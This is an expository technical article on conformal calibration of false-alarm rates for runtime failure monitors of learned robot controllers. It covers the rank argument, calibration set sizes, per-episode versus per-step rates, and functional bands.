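# Conformal calibration of false-alarm rates for runtime monitors of learned controllers

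## Runtime monitors and the conformal threshold

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model that chooses a machine's actions from its observations. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the controller while it acts. It computes a running score, which is higher when the controller's behaviour is more abnormal, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Conformal calibration is a statistical method that sets this threshold using the scores of a modest number of recorded normal runs. A further normal run will exceed the threshold with at most a chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the scores.

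Monitors matter because learned controllers still fail, often in ways that nobody can list beforehand. For vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions, *SAFE* (2025) gives success rates of 80 to 90% on tasks seen in training and 30 to 60% on new ones. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) says that monitoring scales much further than verifying a policy before deployment but gives weaker guarantees.

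Conformal prediction, a way of attaching reliable error rates to predictions, is older than today's robot policies. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set it out in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the split version, which trains on one part of the data and calibrates on another, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Laxhammar introduced conformal anomaly detection in 2014, and Laxhammar and Falkman added a split version in 2015. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) describes how they applied it to maritime surveillance, where the anomalies were unusual trajectories. By 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos were using the technique on cyber-physical systems such as autonomous vehicles, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection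 for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025).

### From observation to response

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated task in which a robot arm must push two blocks on a table into the boxes that match their colours. The policy, learned from demonstrations, receives one or two camera images and the arm's position, and outputs a short sequence of actions. The arm carries out the first few, and then the policy plans again from new observations. One complete run of the task is an episode (many papers write "rollout" or "trajectory"). To provoke failures, the researchers changed the size of the blocks and moved the boxes. A useful monitor's score rises when such changes are about to make the arm fail.

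Monitors can use very different scores, some of which measure how novel the observations are. Römer and colleagues use two neural networks, one with frozen random weights and the other trained to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful episodes. The score is the gap between the two outputs, which is small on familiar scenes and larger on unfamiliar ones. Summing the gap over a short window keeps a single odd camera frame from setting off the alarm.

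Other scores use the policy's actions. Many current policies are generative, so the same scene can yield a different motion each time the policy runs. Spread alone is weak evidence of failure, since grasping a block from the left and from the right may both be fine. Römer and colleagues therefore sample a batch of action sequences and estimate their entropy, which is low when the samples cluster around a few clear options and higher when they scatter. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, compares the actions planned at one moment with those planned shortly afterwards, over the period both plans cover, and adds up the discrepancies. The total grows quickly if an arm keeps switching between two ways around an obstacle.

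Engineers can also train the score directly if they have recordings of failed episodes. The detector in *SAFE* is a small network that maps the policy's internal activations to a single score. It learns from whole episodes labelled as successes or failures, without labels for when each failure occurred. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses the same kind of detector but trains and calibrates it on different data.

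All of these use the same alarm rule. As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states it, the monitor declares a failure at the first time step at which the score reaches the threshold. The response to an alarm is a design choice. Agia's system stops the arm. *SAFE* also mentions backtracking and asking for help, with a person taking over the controls if necessary, and Römer and colleagues add switching to a safe fallback or having an expert demonstrate the task.

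All of these responses do some harm when nothing was wrong. The blocks stay unsorted while somebody walks over to look, and Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that frequent false alarms tire operators and erode their trust. However, a threshold high enough to prevent false alarms may let the arm fail undetected. Ideally one would tune the threshold on both successes and failures, but staging failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many kinds of failure to collect. Successful episodes are much easier to get, and conformal calibration needs only these. Römer and colleagues used 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The episodes are kept apart from the training data and form the calibration set, and the user picks a target false-alarm rate, alpha.

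### Exchangeability

Suppose each episode contributes one number, such as the novelty score when the gripper reaches the first block. This is a simplification, because a real monitor computes a score at every time step, and neighbouring steps are similar. There are then n calibration scores and one new score from an episode during deployment.

The method requires these n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, illustrate this with a bag of shuffled tiles, each marked with one value. The values are exchangeable if, for a person who sees only the tiles, every original order is as likely as if the tiles had been drawn from the bag at random.

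Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable values need not be independent. Suppose we have two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, and we pick one at random and toss it twice. The probability of two heads is 0.41, as is the probability of two tails, while heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09. Swapping the tosses leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are far from independent, because the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5 overall but 0.82 if the first toss was heads.

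Similarly, if the lamp above the sorting table has an unknown brightness that stays fixed throughout calibration and use, it shifts all the scores together, which makes them dependent but leaves them exchangeable. Replacing the lamp after calibration breaks exchangeability, because only the new episode is scored under the new lamp. Exchangeable scores also share one distribution, so the assumption can hold only if the new episode is normal, like the calibration episodes. The results below therefore do not bound the chance of catching an episode that fails.

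### The rank argument

We assume for now that no two of the n + 1 scores (the n calibration scores and the new score) are equal. If we sort them from smallest to largest, the new score is equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 positions because the scores are exchangeable. The argument requires no other assumptions about the scores.

Now let the threshold be the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score exceeds it exactly when at least k calibration scores lie below the new one, that is, when the new score lands in position k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such positions, so the probability of an alarm is

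(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = 1 − k / (n + 1).

This is at most alpha when k is at least (n + 1)(1 − alpha). A higher threshold would only make the monitor less sensitive, so the sensible choice is the smallest whole number that qualifies:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the split conformal threshold. Without ties the false-alarm probability also stays above alpha − 1/(n + 1), so a large calibration set brings it close to the target from below. Ties can only reduce it, provided the monitor alarms when the score is strictly above the threshold. The probability averages over the draw of the calibration episodes as well as the new one.

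The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new score along with the n calibration scores. With 20 calibration scores and a target of 5%, it gives k = 20, so the threshold is the largest calibration score, and a new normal score exceeds it with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. Using n instead would give the 19th smallest score. Although 95% of the calibration scores lie at or below that value, a new normal score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the target.

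One can run the same test without computing a threshold at all. Count the calibration scores that are at least as large as the new one, add one for the new score itself, and divide by n + 1:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1).

This fraction is the conformal p-value, and the monitor raises an alarm when p is at most alpha. This rule always agrees with the threshold rule, because p is at most alpha exactly when at least (n + 1)(1 − alpha) calibration scores lie strictly below the new score, which is also the condition for exceeding the k-th smallest. If there are 19 sorting episodes in the calibration set and the new score is higher than 17 of them, p is 3/20, or 0.15, and a monitor with a 5% target does not raise an alarm. The p-value has the advantage of showing how close the decision was.

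### The smallest usable calibration set

With n = 19 and alpha = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − alpha) is 19, so the threshold is the largest of the recorded scores. A new normal episode has a one in twenty chance of scoring higher than all 19, which is the 5% false-alarm rate the user asked for.

With one fewer episode, the method no longer gives a usable threshold. For n = 18, the formula gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. Even the highest of them is too low, since a new normal score exceeds it with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. The lemma in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles this case by adding an artificial score of infinity to the calibration scores. The threshold is then infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% but makes the monitor useless. The smallest p-value that n episodes can produce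 is 1/(n + 1), which must be no larger than alpha. A 10% target therefore requires at least 9 normal episodes, a 1% target at least 99, and a 0.1% target at least 999.

The table shows the rule at a target rate of 5%, for scores without ties.

| Calibration episodes | Threshold | Probability that a normal score exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none (an 11th score is missing) | 0 |
| 18 | none (a 19th score is missing) | 0 |
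| 19 | largest score | 5.0% |
| 38 | largest score | 2.6% |
| 39 | second-largest score | 5.0% |
| 50 | second-largest score | 3.9% |
| 99 | fifth-largest score | 5.0% |

Robotics experiments run into this limit. Agia calibrated a monitor for a real chair-pushing robot on 10 successful episodes and set the threshold at the 95th quantile of their scores. A new normal score exceeds the largest of ten with probability 1/11, or 9.1%, so ten episodes cannot guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate. The monitor raised one false alarm in ten successful test episodes, but ten episodes are too few to distinguish a 5% rate from a 9% rate. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%. They had ten episodes for each real task, so the rank argument gives a single threshold only at the 10% target.

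Dropping the assumption of a particular distribution need not reduce precision much once the calibration set reaches the minimum size. Shafer and Vovk take 19 numbers that students generated in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn, and predict the twentieth at the 95% level. R. A. Fisher's formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives an interval from 9.55 to 23.51. The conformal method, which scores each number by its distance from the average, gives 10 to about 23.8. For whole numbers, both intervals are "between 10 and 23", and the twentieth number was 16.

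### What a poor score costs

A low false-alarm rate alone is not evidence that a monitor works, because the rank argument holds even if the score measures nothing relevant. For example, a monitor for the sorting arm could ignore the arm and draw a random number in each episode. Its calibrated false-alarm rate would still be at most alpha, because the random numbers are exchangeable. But it would also raise an alarm in at most a fraction alpha of the failures, which makes it useless.

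Less extreme scores show the same pattern. Shafer and Vovk predicted which of two species an iris belonged to from the length of its sepals, using 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers and a required confidence of 92%. When they scored a flower by its distance from the average of its species, the predictions were correct 918 times, but 477 of them named both species and so were uninformative. When they scored it by comparison with its nearest neighbours, the predictions were correct 959 times, but 795 were uninformative. Both scores gave roughly the promised accuracy or better, though the nearest-neighbour score gave informative predictions less often.

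A monitor with a calibrated false-alarm rate can still miss many failures. Agia calibrated several scores at the 95th quantile, using 50 normal episodes of a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. Under ordinary conditions, the variance of the policy's sampled outputs and the best version of Agia's consistency score both raised false alarms in 6% of successful episodes. Across all test episodes, including those with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the variance score caught 26% of the failures and the consistency score caught 99%.

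Any score can be used, provided it is fixed before calibration starts and the calibration episodes play no part in choosing it. Römer and colleagues knowingly break this rule by training their novelty network and setting its threshold on the same successful episodes. They note that their bound then no longer holds rigorously, although the shortcut worked well in their experiments. The threshold may be too low because a network tends to find the episodes it trained on more familiar than an equally normal new one. The new episode's score is then no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

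## What counts as a false alarm

The rank argument applies to a single score per episode. When a monitor computes a score at every time step, there are many chances for a score to exceed the threshold, especially on machines that run for weeks without a break. Papers on monitoring use "false-alarm rate" for at least five different quantities, and a monitor can have a low value of one and a high value of another. They also differ on which episodes count as normal, and therefore on which alarms are false.

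### Five rates

Let s_t be the score at time step t and q the threshold, which may vary with t. Let T be the time step of the first alarm, with T = ∞ if there is none. All quantities in the table refer to normal operation.

| Quantity | Formula | Kind of system it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step false-alarm rate | P(s_t > q) at a given step t | A single check at a known moment, such as just before a gripper closes |
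| Per-episode false-alarm rate | P(s_t > q for at least one t from 1 to L), where L is the episode's length | Tasks with a start and an end, where any alarm stops the run |
| Long-run alarm rate | Number of steps t ≤ N with s_t > q, divided by N, for large N | Continuous operation where the cost grows with the time spent in alarm, as for a vehicle that slows down during alarms |
| Probability of ever raising an alarm | P(T < ∞) | Unending operation where one alarm has drastic results, such as withdrawing the controller from service |
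| Average run length | E[T], the average time to a false alarm | Unending operation where somebody inspects the machine after each alarm and restarts it |

The per-step false-alarm rate alone does not determine the probability of a false alarm during an episode. Suppose an episode of the block-sorting task lasts 200 steps and the per-step rate is 1%. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that the score exceeds the threshold at every step or at none, the probability is 1%. The union bound, which is the sum of the per-step rates, holds under any dependence, but here it is 200 × 0.01 = 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

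Episodes average two alarm steps whether alarms are perfectly correlated across steps or independent. Under perfect correlation, all the alarm steps fall in one episode out of a hundred, while under independence they are spread over most episodes. If every episode had exactly two alarm steps, the per-episode rate would be 100%.

We could make the per-step rate small enough for the union bound to be useful. To keep the per-episode rate at or below 5% over 200 steps, each step's rate could be at most 0.025%. Calibrating a conformal threshold at that rate takes at least 3,999 normal episodes, compared with 19 for a single score per episode at 5%.

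Real scores usually lie between the two extremes, because neighbouring steps are similar but not identical. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives a simulated example from a related problem, searching a sequence of observations for the moment when their distribution changed. Thresholds calibrated for one candidate moment gave false-alarm rates of 4.2 to 5.7% at that moment, but 30 to 51% when applied to the highest score over all candidate moments. The same effect occurs in robot monitors. The monitor of Römer and colleagues raised an alarm in 35% of successful test episodes with thresholds set separately for each step, and in 16% with a functional band calibrated on whole episodes.

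If a system has several monitors, the false-alarm count also depends on whether it covers a single monitor or the whole system. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that evaluates the current camera image with a predictor that evaluates the consequences of the next planned actions, and the system raises an alarm if either does. If each has a per-episode false-alarm rate of at most alpha, the union bound limits the combined rate to 2 × alpha. In one test with alpha at 15%, the detector raised an alarm in 14 of 75 successful episodes and the predictor in 13. Only six episodes set off both, so the combined system raised an alarm in 21, or 28%.

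Even a modest per-episode false-alarm rate can cause frequent stops. At 10 steps a second, a 200-step episode takes 20 seconds, so an arm working without pause completes 180 episodes an hour. A 5% rate then means nine unnecessary stops an hour. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many such stops are tolerable when every alarm ends the attempt and the robot starts again. In their simulated manipulation tasks, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it also stopped more than 2.0 to 3.3% of the episodes that would have succeeded.

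### Operation without an end

A machine that runs continuously has no episodes over which to count false alarms. At 10 steps a second, a long-run alarm rate of 1% means 360 alarm steps an hour. For a vehicle that slows down only while the alarm is on, this is 36 seconds of slow driving, which may be acceptable. If a person has to respond each time, the grouping of alarm steps also matters. At the same long-run rate, isolated alarm steps interrupt that person every ten seconds on average, while bursts of 60 steps interrupt them six times an hour.

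The average run length instead measures the average time to a false alarm. In Song's example, independent tests each raise a false alarm with probability 1/γ. The average wait is γ steps, but a false alarm is certain to happen eventually. At 10 steps a second, an average of one false alarm per eight-hour shift means γ is 288,000. A given shift then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

An average can also hide very early alarms, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step half the time and otherwise stays quiet for two full shifts has an average run length of about one shift, but nobody would keep it. One remedy is to bound the probability of early alarms as well. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas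 (2026) construct detectors with an average run length of at least A and a probability of at most m/A of a false alarm within the first m steps. For A = 288,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first minute is at most about 0.2%.

Bounding the probability of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter. If P(T < ∞) is at most 1%, the probability of a false alarm in any finite period is also at most 1%. The average run length is infinite, because with probability at least 99% the monitor never raises a false alarm. However, detection is slower. In Saha and Ramdas's analysis, the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, because the monitor must spread a fixed false-alarm probability over an unlimited future.

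*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) offers a compromise for people who budget alarms by the month. It bounds the probability of at least one false alarm in each window of a chosen length, such as 30 days. The bound applies to every window after an initial run-in period, including those late in deployment.

### Three meanings of "normal"

Each of these rates is a probability or an average under normal operation, so its value depends on what "normal" means. In robotics it usually means successful. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, for example, states its guarantee for new successful episodes. Monitors that measure novelty instead count an episode as normal if it resembles the training data. *SAFE* describes such methods as taking successful runs as the norm and treating any deviation as a failure.

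"Normal" can also mean safe. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a false alarm is an alert during a safe run, and human judgements determine which states are unsafe. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines normal operation using a barrier certificate, a function B of the machine's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B has these properties, a machine starting in state x stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x). Because B is learned from data, this last property may fail in use. The monitor treats operation as normal while B does not rise on average, and it bounds the probability of any alarm during an episode, however long the episode lasts. An alarm is evidence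 against the certificate, so a drone in unexpected wind could trigger one without leaving the safe region.

The table applies these meanings to an alarm in three episodes of the sorting task.

| Episode | Normal means successful | Normal means like the training data | Normal means safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in new positions, both blocks sorted | False alarm | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Boxes in usual positions, a block pushed off the table | Correct alarm | False alarm | False alarm, unless the block can hurt someone |
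| Boxes in usual positions, both blocks sorted, arm swings over a walkway as it did in the demonstrations | False alarm | False alarm | Correct alarm |

Cases like the first two are common. Römer and colleagues recorded how often their policies succeeded in familiar and in altered settings. From their figures we can work out how a perfect novelty detector would perform if it raised an alarm in every altered setting and in no familiar one. It would never raise a false alarm if "normal" means resembling the training data, but it would make the errors shown in the last two columns if "normal" means successful.

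| Simulated task | Success rate, familiar setting | Success rate, altered setting | Successful episodes with an alarm | Failed episodes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 89% | 57% | 66% | 8% |
| Stacking blocks | 60% | 36% | 64% | 17% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 40% | 29% | 42% | 46% |

The last two columns depend on the mix of test episodes. Three quarters of the episodes had altered settings in the first two tasks, and half did in the third. If fewer episodes had altered settings, the detector would raise alarms in fewer successful episodes and miss more failures.

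How much novelty matters also depends on what has changed. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the vision-language-action model π0 on a benchmark that alters one aspect of a scene at a time. The policy completed 94% of the original tasks, 80% under changed lighting and 16% with a changed camera. An alarm triggered by the new lighting would correctly detect the change, but the policy would still succeed about four times out of five. The alarm is useful if it prompts someone to record a demonstration under the new lighting, but stopping the arm would usually waste time. Römer and colleagues therefore require high action uncertainty as well as novelty before their monitor raises an alarm.

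### How the calibration data fix the definition

Whichever of these meanings a monitor's designer intends, the guarantee covers only new episodes that are exchangeable with the calibration episodes. If the calibration set contains only successful sorting episodes with the boxes in their usual places, the bound covers only further episodes of that kind. Agia says that the calibration gives no guarantee against false alarms on successes in unfamiliar conditions. Such a guarantee would require either failure data for calibration or assumptions about those conditions.

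If we add successful episodes with moved boxes to the calibration set, they also count as normal. A novelty score tends to be higher on them, so the threshold rises and the monitor becomes less sensitive to failures. The bound applies to the mixture, so the false-alarm rate on moved-box episodes may still exceed it. If these episodes make up a tenth of normal operation, an overall rate of 5% could mean alarms in half of them and in none of the others.

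Calibrating on every recorded episode, including failures, would be a mistake because the bound would then limit correct alarms as well as false ones. If the policy fails in 40% of its episodes and the monitor raises an alarm in at most 5% of all episodes, it catches at most one failure in eight.

Calibrating on bad examples alone limits missed alarms instead of false alarms. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* describes a monitor that raises an alert when the current state is close enough to a recorded error state. The method bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state without a warning, but it puts no guaranteed limit on false alarms, which can increase as the user asks for fewer misses.

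### Failure is not always clear-cut

Even if "normal" simply means successful, an alarm can be correct for the step at which it sounds but false for the episode as a whole. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) examined robot recordings frame by frame and marked the step at which the robot first clearly deviated from its task. If the robot recovered and finished the task, they also marked the step of recovery. An alarm between these two steps is correct if we judge by step but false if we judge by episode. An alarm before the deviation in an episode that later fails is false by step but correct by episode. Ma and colleagues evaluate their detector by step but calibrate its threshold on successful episodes, so episodes with a recovery count as normal when the threshold is set.

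When an alarm stops the robot, nobody sees how the episode would have ended, so nobody can tell whether the alarm was false. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues get around this in simulation. They restore the saved state of the robot and the policy at many points of an episode and let the policy continue several times from each point, with small random changes to its actions. In 14 of 66 failed episodes of one policy, there was a point at which the policy had an estimated chance of at least one half of completing the task if it carried on. An alarm at that point would still count as correct if judged by the episode's outcome, since the episode failed.

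## Calibrating on whole episodes

For a robot that stops at its first alarm, the per-episode false-alarm rate is usually the one that matters. Bounding it one step at a time can take thousands of calibration episodes. Treating each episode as a single data point takes far fewer. The rank argument needs only one number per episode, and the highest score is sufficient.

### The episode maximum

Suppose we have recorded n normal episodes. Let s_i(t) be the score of episode i at step t, and let M_i be the highest score in that episode. We set the threshold q to the k-th smallest of the n maxima, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉ as before. At runtime, the monitor compares every score of a new episode with q.

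A new episode sets off an alarm at some step exactly when its own maximum M exceeds q, so

P(s(t) > q for at least one t) = P(M > q).

If the n + 1 episodes are exchangeable, their maxima are too, because we compute each maximum from its own episode by the same rule. The rank argument therefore applies to the maxima, and P(M > q) is at most alpha.

The proof requires exchangeability only between episodes. It makes no assumption about how the scores within an episode relate to each other, so the bound is the same whether they are independent or almost identical from one step to the next.

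With 50 calibration episodes and a 10% target, (n + 1)(1 − alpha) is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest maximum. Four recorded maxima exceed it. The maximum of a new normal episode can fall in 51 positions among the recorded ones, and five of these are above the threshold, so the per-episode false-alarm rate is 5/51, or 9.8%. If each episode has 200 steps, the calibration set contains 10,000 scores but only 50 data points for this purpose. A 5% target needs at least 19 episodes whether they last 200 steps or 20,000, although longer episodes tend to have higher maxima, which raise the threshold.

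The score at a given step may depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode, so the proof covers both the sliding windows of Römer and colleagues and running totals such as Agia's consistency score, which first appeared as STAC in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). Agia's score adds up distances, so it never falls during an episode, and its maximum is the final total. The threshold is then roughly the inconsistency that a normal episode accumulates over its full length. If an arm starts to dither early, the alarm goes off only after the arm's total exceeds that amount.

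A running total can also reflect mainly how long an episode has lasted. Römer and colleagues compared totals with sliding windows under the same constant threshold. Totals could be more accurate, but their alarms came much later, and the researchers concluded that totals detect failures mainly because failed episodes last longer. One simulator used in *SAFE* ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would identify every failure. *SAFE* therefore cuts all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one to compare scores fairly.

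### A threshold that follows the task

Liu and colleagues point out that normal scores can differ between free movement, contact, grasping and placing. If they peak during the grasp, most of the episode maxima come from the grasp, and a constant threshold is too high for the rest of the episode.

A functional band is a threshold that varies over the episode and still bounds the per-episode rate. The construction comes from Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, who developed it for statistics on whole curves and applied it to records of children's growth. For a monitor, each curve is the score of one episode over time. The construction has four steps:

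1. Split the calibration episodes at random into two sets, A and B.
2. From set A, compute a mean curve μ(t) and a width curve w(t), which is larger at steps where normal scores vary more.
3. For each episode i in set B, compute its largest scaled deviation, R_i = max over t of (s_i(t) − μ(t)) / w(t).
4. Let m be the number of episodes in set B, and let c be the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉-th smallest of the R_i. The threshold at step t is μ(t) + c × w(t).

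A new score curve rises above this threshold at some step exactly when its largest scaled deviation R exceeds c. Given set A, the curves μ and w are fixed, and we compute R by the same rule for the new episode as for those in set B. These m + 1 values are therefore exchangeable, and the probability that R exceeds c is at most alpha. This bound holds for any μ and w computed from set A alone, although a badly chosen curve makes the monitor less sensitive.

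This example uses three moments of the sorting task. Suppose set A gave the means and widths below, and set B gave c = 1.2.

| Moment | Mean normal score | Width | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the block | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Making contact | 4 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Pushing it into the box | 2 | 1 | 3.2 |

An episode in set B with scores of 1.3, 6 and 2.5 has scaled deviations of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.5, so it contributes R = 1.0. Suppose that in a new episode the arm heads for the wrong block, which raises the score to 3 during the approach. This is well above the band's limit of 1.6, so the monitor raises an alarm. A constant threshold would have to be around 6 to allow for the scores at contact, so it would not raise an alarm here.

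Diquigiovanni and colleagues also explain why the region should be a band. A band has a separate limit for each moment, so a monitor can check the current score without waiting for the rest of the episode. If the region were defined differently, for example as all curves within a certain overall distance of the mean, whether a value at one moment is acceptable would depend on the values at other moments.

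Liu and colleagues describe one way to compute the width curve. They put about 30% of the successful episodes in set A and 70% in set B. They find each set A episode's largest distance from the mean curve and discard roughly the fraction alpha of episodes for which it is most extreme. The width at each step is the largest distance from the mean among the remaining episodes, plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The width therefore depends on the target rate. With 15 episodes in set A, a 10% target discards none of them and a 20% target discards two. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) recommends this dependence particularly for curves that deviate from their mean in unusual ways.

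The split leaves fewer episodes for choosing c. If we divide 50 episodes into 15 and 35, a 10% target gives ⌈36 × 0.9⌉ = 33, so c is the 33rd smallest of 35 values and the false-alarm rate is 3/36, or 8.3%. The constant threshold came closer to the target, at 9.8%, because it used all 50 episodes. The split has a larger effect on small sets. Römer and colleagues had ten episodes for each real robot task, and at least one has to supply the mean curve. That leaves at most nine values for choosing c, so the target cannot be below 10%.

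The band can also be stricter than necessary if low scores count as abnormal. Römer and colleagues start from a two-sided band and then drop its lower edge, since a low score should not raise an alarm. The false-alarm bound still holds, because a curve that stays inside the band also stays below its upper edge. However, some of the permitted 10% are then episodes with unusually low scores, which never set off an alarm. If normal scores deviate upwards and downwards about equally, the actual false-alarm rate is roughly half the target. Liu and colleagues avoid this by counting only upward deviations, as in step 3 above.

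### The band in robot monitors

The first conformal monitors for generative robot policies, such as STAC, used a constant threshold. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with the band. Its monitor works in two stages. The first turns the policy's observations, its planned actions, or both into a single score, using only successful episodes. The second computes the band's mean and width at each step from a calibration set of successful runs. The score that worked best comes from a network that learns to convert familiar observations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to end up far from the centre of the bell, so the score is the squared distance from the centre.

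Xu and colleagues report that their monitor detects failures more accurately and sooner than STAC. But STAC kept its own constant threshold while all the other scores used the time-varying band, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the band rather than the score.

*SAFE* adopted the band for a multi-task detector, with a guarantee that the probability of an alarm at any time during a new successful episode is at most alpha. It calibrated the detector on tasks seen in training and tested it on unseen tasks, which the guarantee does not cover. In these tests, the share of successful episodes without an alarm fell below 1 − alpha on three of five benchmarks.

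Researchers have continued to calibrate on whole episodes in 2026. Liu and colleagues list several recent monitors that do so, including Foresight, which evaluates the predicted consequences of the robot's actions. For their own monitor, they tried bands and separate thresholds for each moment, each with three ways of measuring time.

### Separate thresholds at each step

The band bounds the per-episode false-alarm rate because each calibration episode contributes the deviation at its worst step. Taking the 1 − alpha quantile of the calibration scores at each step separately also gives a threshold that rises and falls with the task, but it bounds only the per-step rate.

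Römer and colleagues compared the two approaches with a constant threshold. The table shows the results of their combined monitor, averaged over three simulated and two real tasks and over ten target rates from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Successful episodes without an alarm | Failed episodes with an alarm | Average time of correct alarms, as a share of the maximum episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
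| Functional band | 84% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Constant, from episode maxima | 87% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Separate for each step | 65% | 91% | 0.30 |

The separate thresholds caught the most failures and caught them earliest, but also raised the most false alarms. The band raised about as many false alarms as the constant threshold and caught clearly more failures, as expected if normal scores change over the episode.

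The average target false-alarm rate in this experiment was 5.5%, but the band's actual rate was 16% and the constant threshold's was 13%. This does not contradict the proof, because most of the successful test episodes came from settings different from those in the calibration set. Altered settings account for 42 to 66% of the successes in the simulated tasks and all of them in the two real tasks. Averaged over the five tasks, about three quarters of the successes fall outside the guarantee. If the band met the target exactly on the remaining quarter, false alarms in about one in five of the altered successes would produce its overall rate of 16%.

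Römer and colleagues give the same explanation for the missed target and suspect that a larger calibration set and separate episodes for training the novelty score would also help. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these possible causes because they do not report the false-alarm rate on successes in familiar settings alone.

The researchers chose their final design using a measure that rewards early detection as well as accuracy, and the separate thresholds also did best on that measure. Their main results therefore come from separate thresholds, to which they say the bound does not apply. As a result, no single monitor in the paper has both the accuracy in those results and the guarantee.

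Separate thresholds produce more false alarms when the score fluctuates more from step to step. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step instead of a sliding window, separate thresholds produced alarms in most successful episodes. A long window helps because neighbouring sums share most of their terms, so the score changes slowly and has fewer distinct opportunities to cross the threshold during an episode.

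Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Separate thresholds raised alarms earlier than a band did, but with lower balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. For a detector monitoring the policy OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 0.74 with a band and 0.62 with separate thresholds. For the policy π0, it was 0.84 with a band and 0.79 with separate thresholds.

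### Where implementations depart from the proof

A monitor can use a functional band and still lack its guarantee, because several common implementation shortcuts invalidate a step of the proof. Some of these shortcuts have much larger effects than others.

The proof uses the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉-th smallest deviation, whereas an ordinary quantile is the ⌈m(1 − alpha)⌉-th smallest. Römer and colleagues include the m + 1 correction in their proof for the constant threshold but omit it from their definition of the band. Liu and colleagues use ordinary quantiles throughout and state that their band comes "without a finite-sample coverage guarantee". The table compares the resulting false-alarm rates for scores without ties.

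| Episodes in set B | Target | Rate with the correction | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 0 (no usable threshold) | 12.5% |
| 35 | 5% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 35 | 10% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| 350 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.3% |

Without the correction, the false-alarm rate exceeds the target by at most (1 − alpha)/(m + 1). The excess hardly matters with hundreds of episodes, but real robot experiments often have ten. Quantile functions that interpolate between neighbouring values, as NumPy's does by default, increase the excess slightly. For 35 episodes and a 10% target, NumPy returns a value between the 31st and 32nd smallest deviations, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate between 11.1% and 13.9%.

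**Reused episodes.** The proof assumes that the score is fixed before calibration. Training the novelty score on the calibration episodes, as Römer and colleagues did, violates this assumption. *SAFE* has a milder form of the problem. It trained the detector on other episodes but used one held-out set both to choose the detector's settings and to calibrate the band. The settings that best separate successes from failures on that set tend to be those under which its successes happened to score low. New successes will score a little higher on average, so the threshold is somewhat too low. The size of the effect depends on how many settings are compared and how similar they are. Liu and colleagues choose among their six kinds of threshold on a validation set and compute the final thresholds from different episodes, which avoids this problem.

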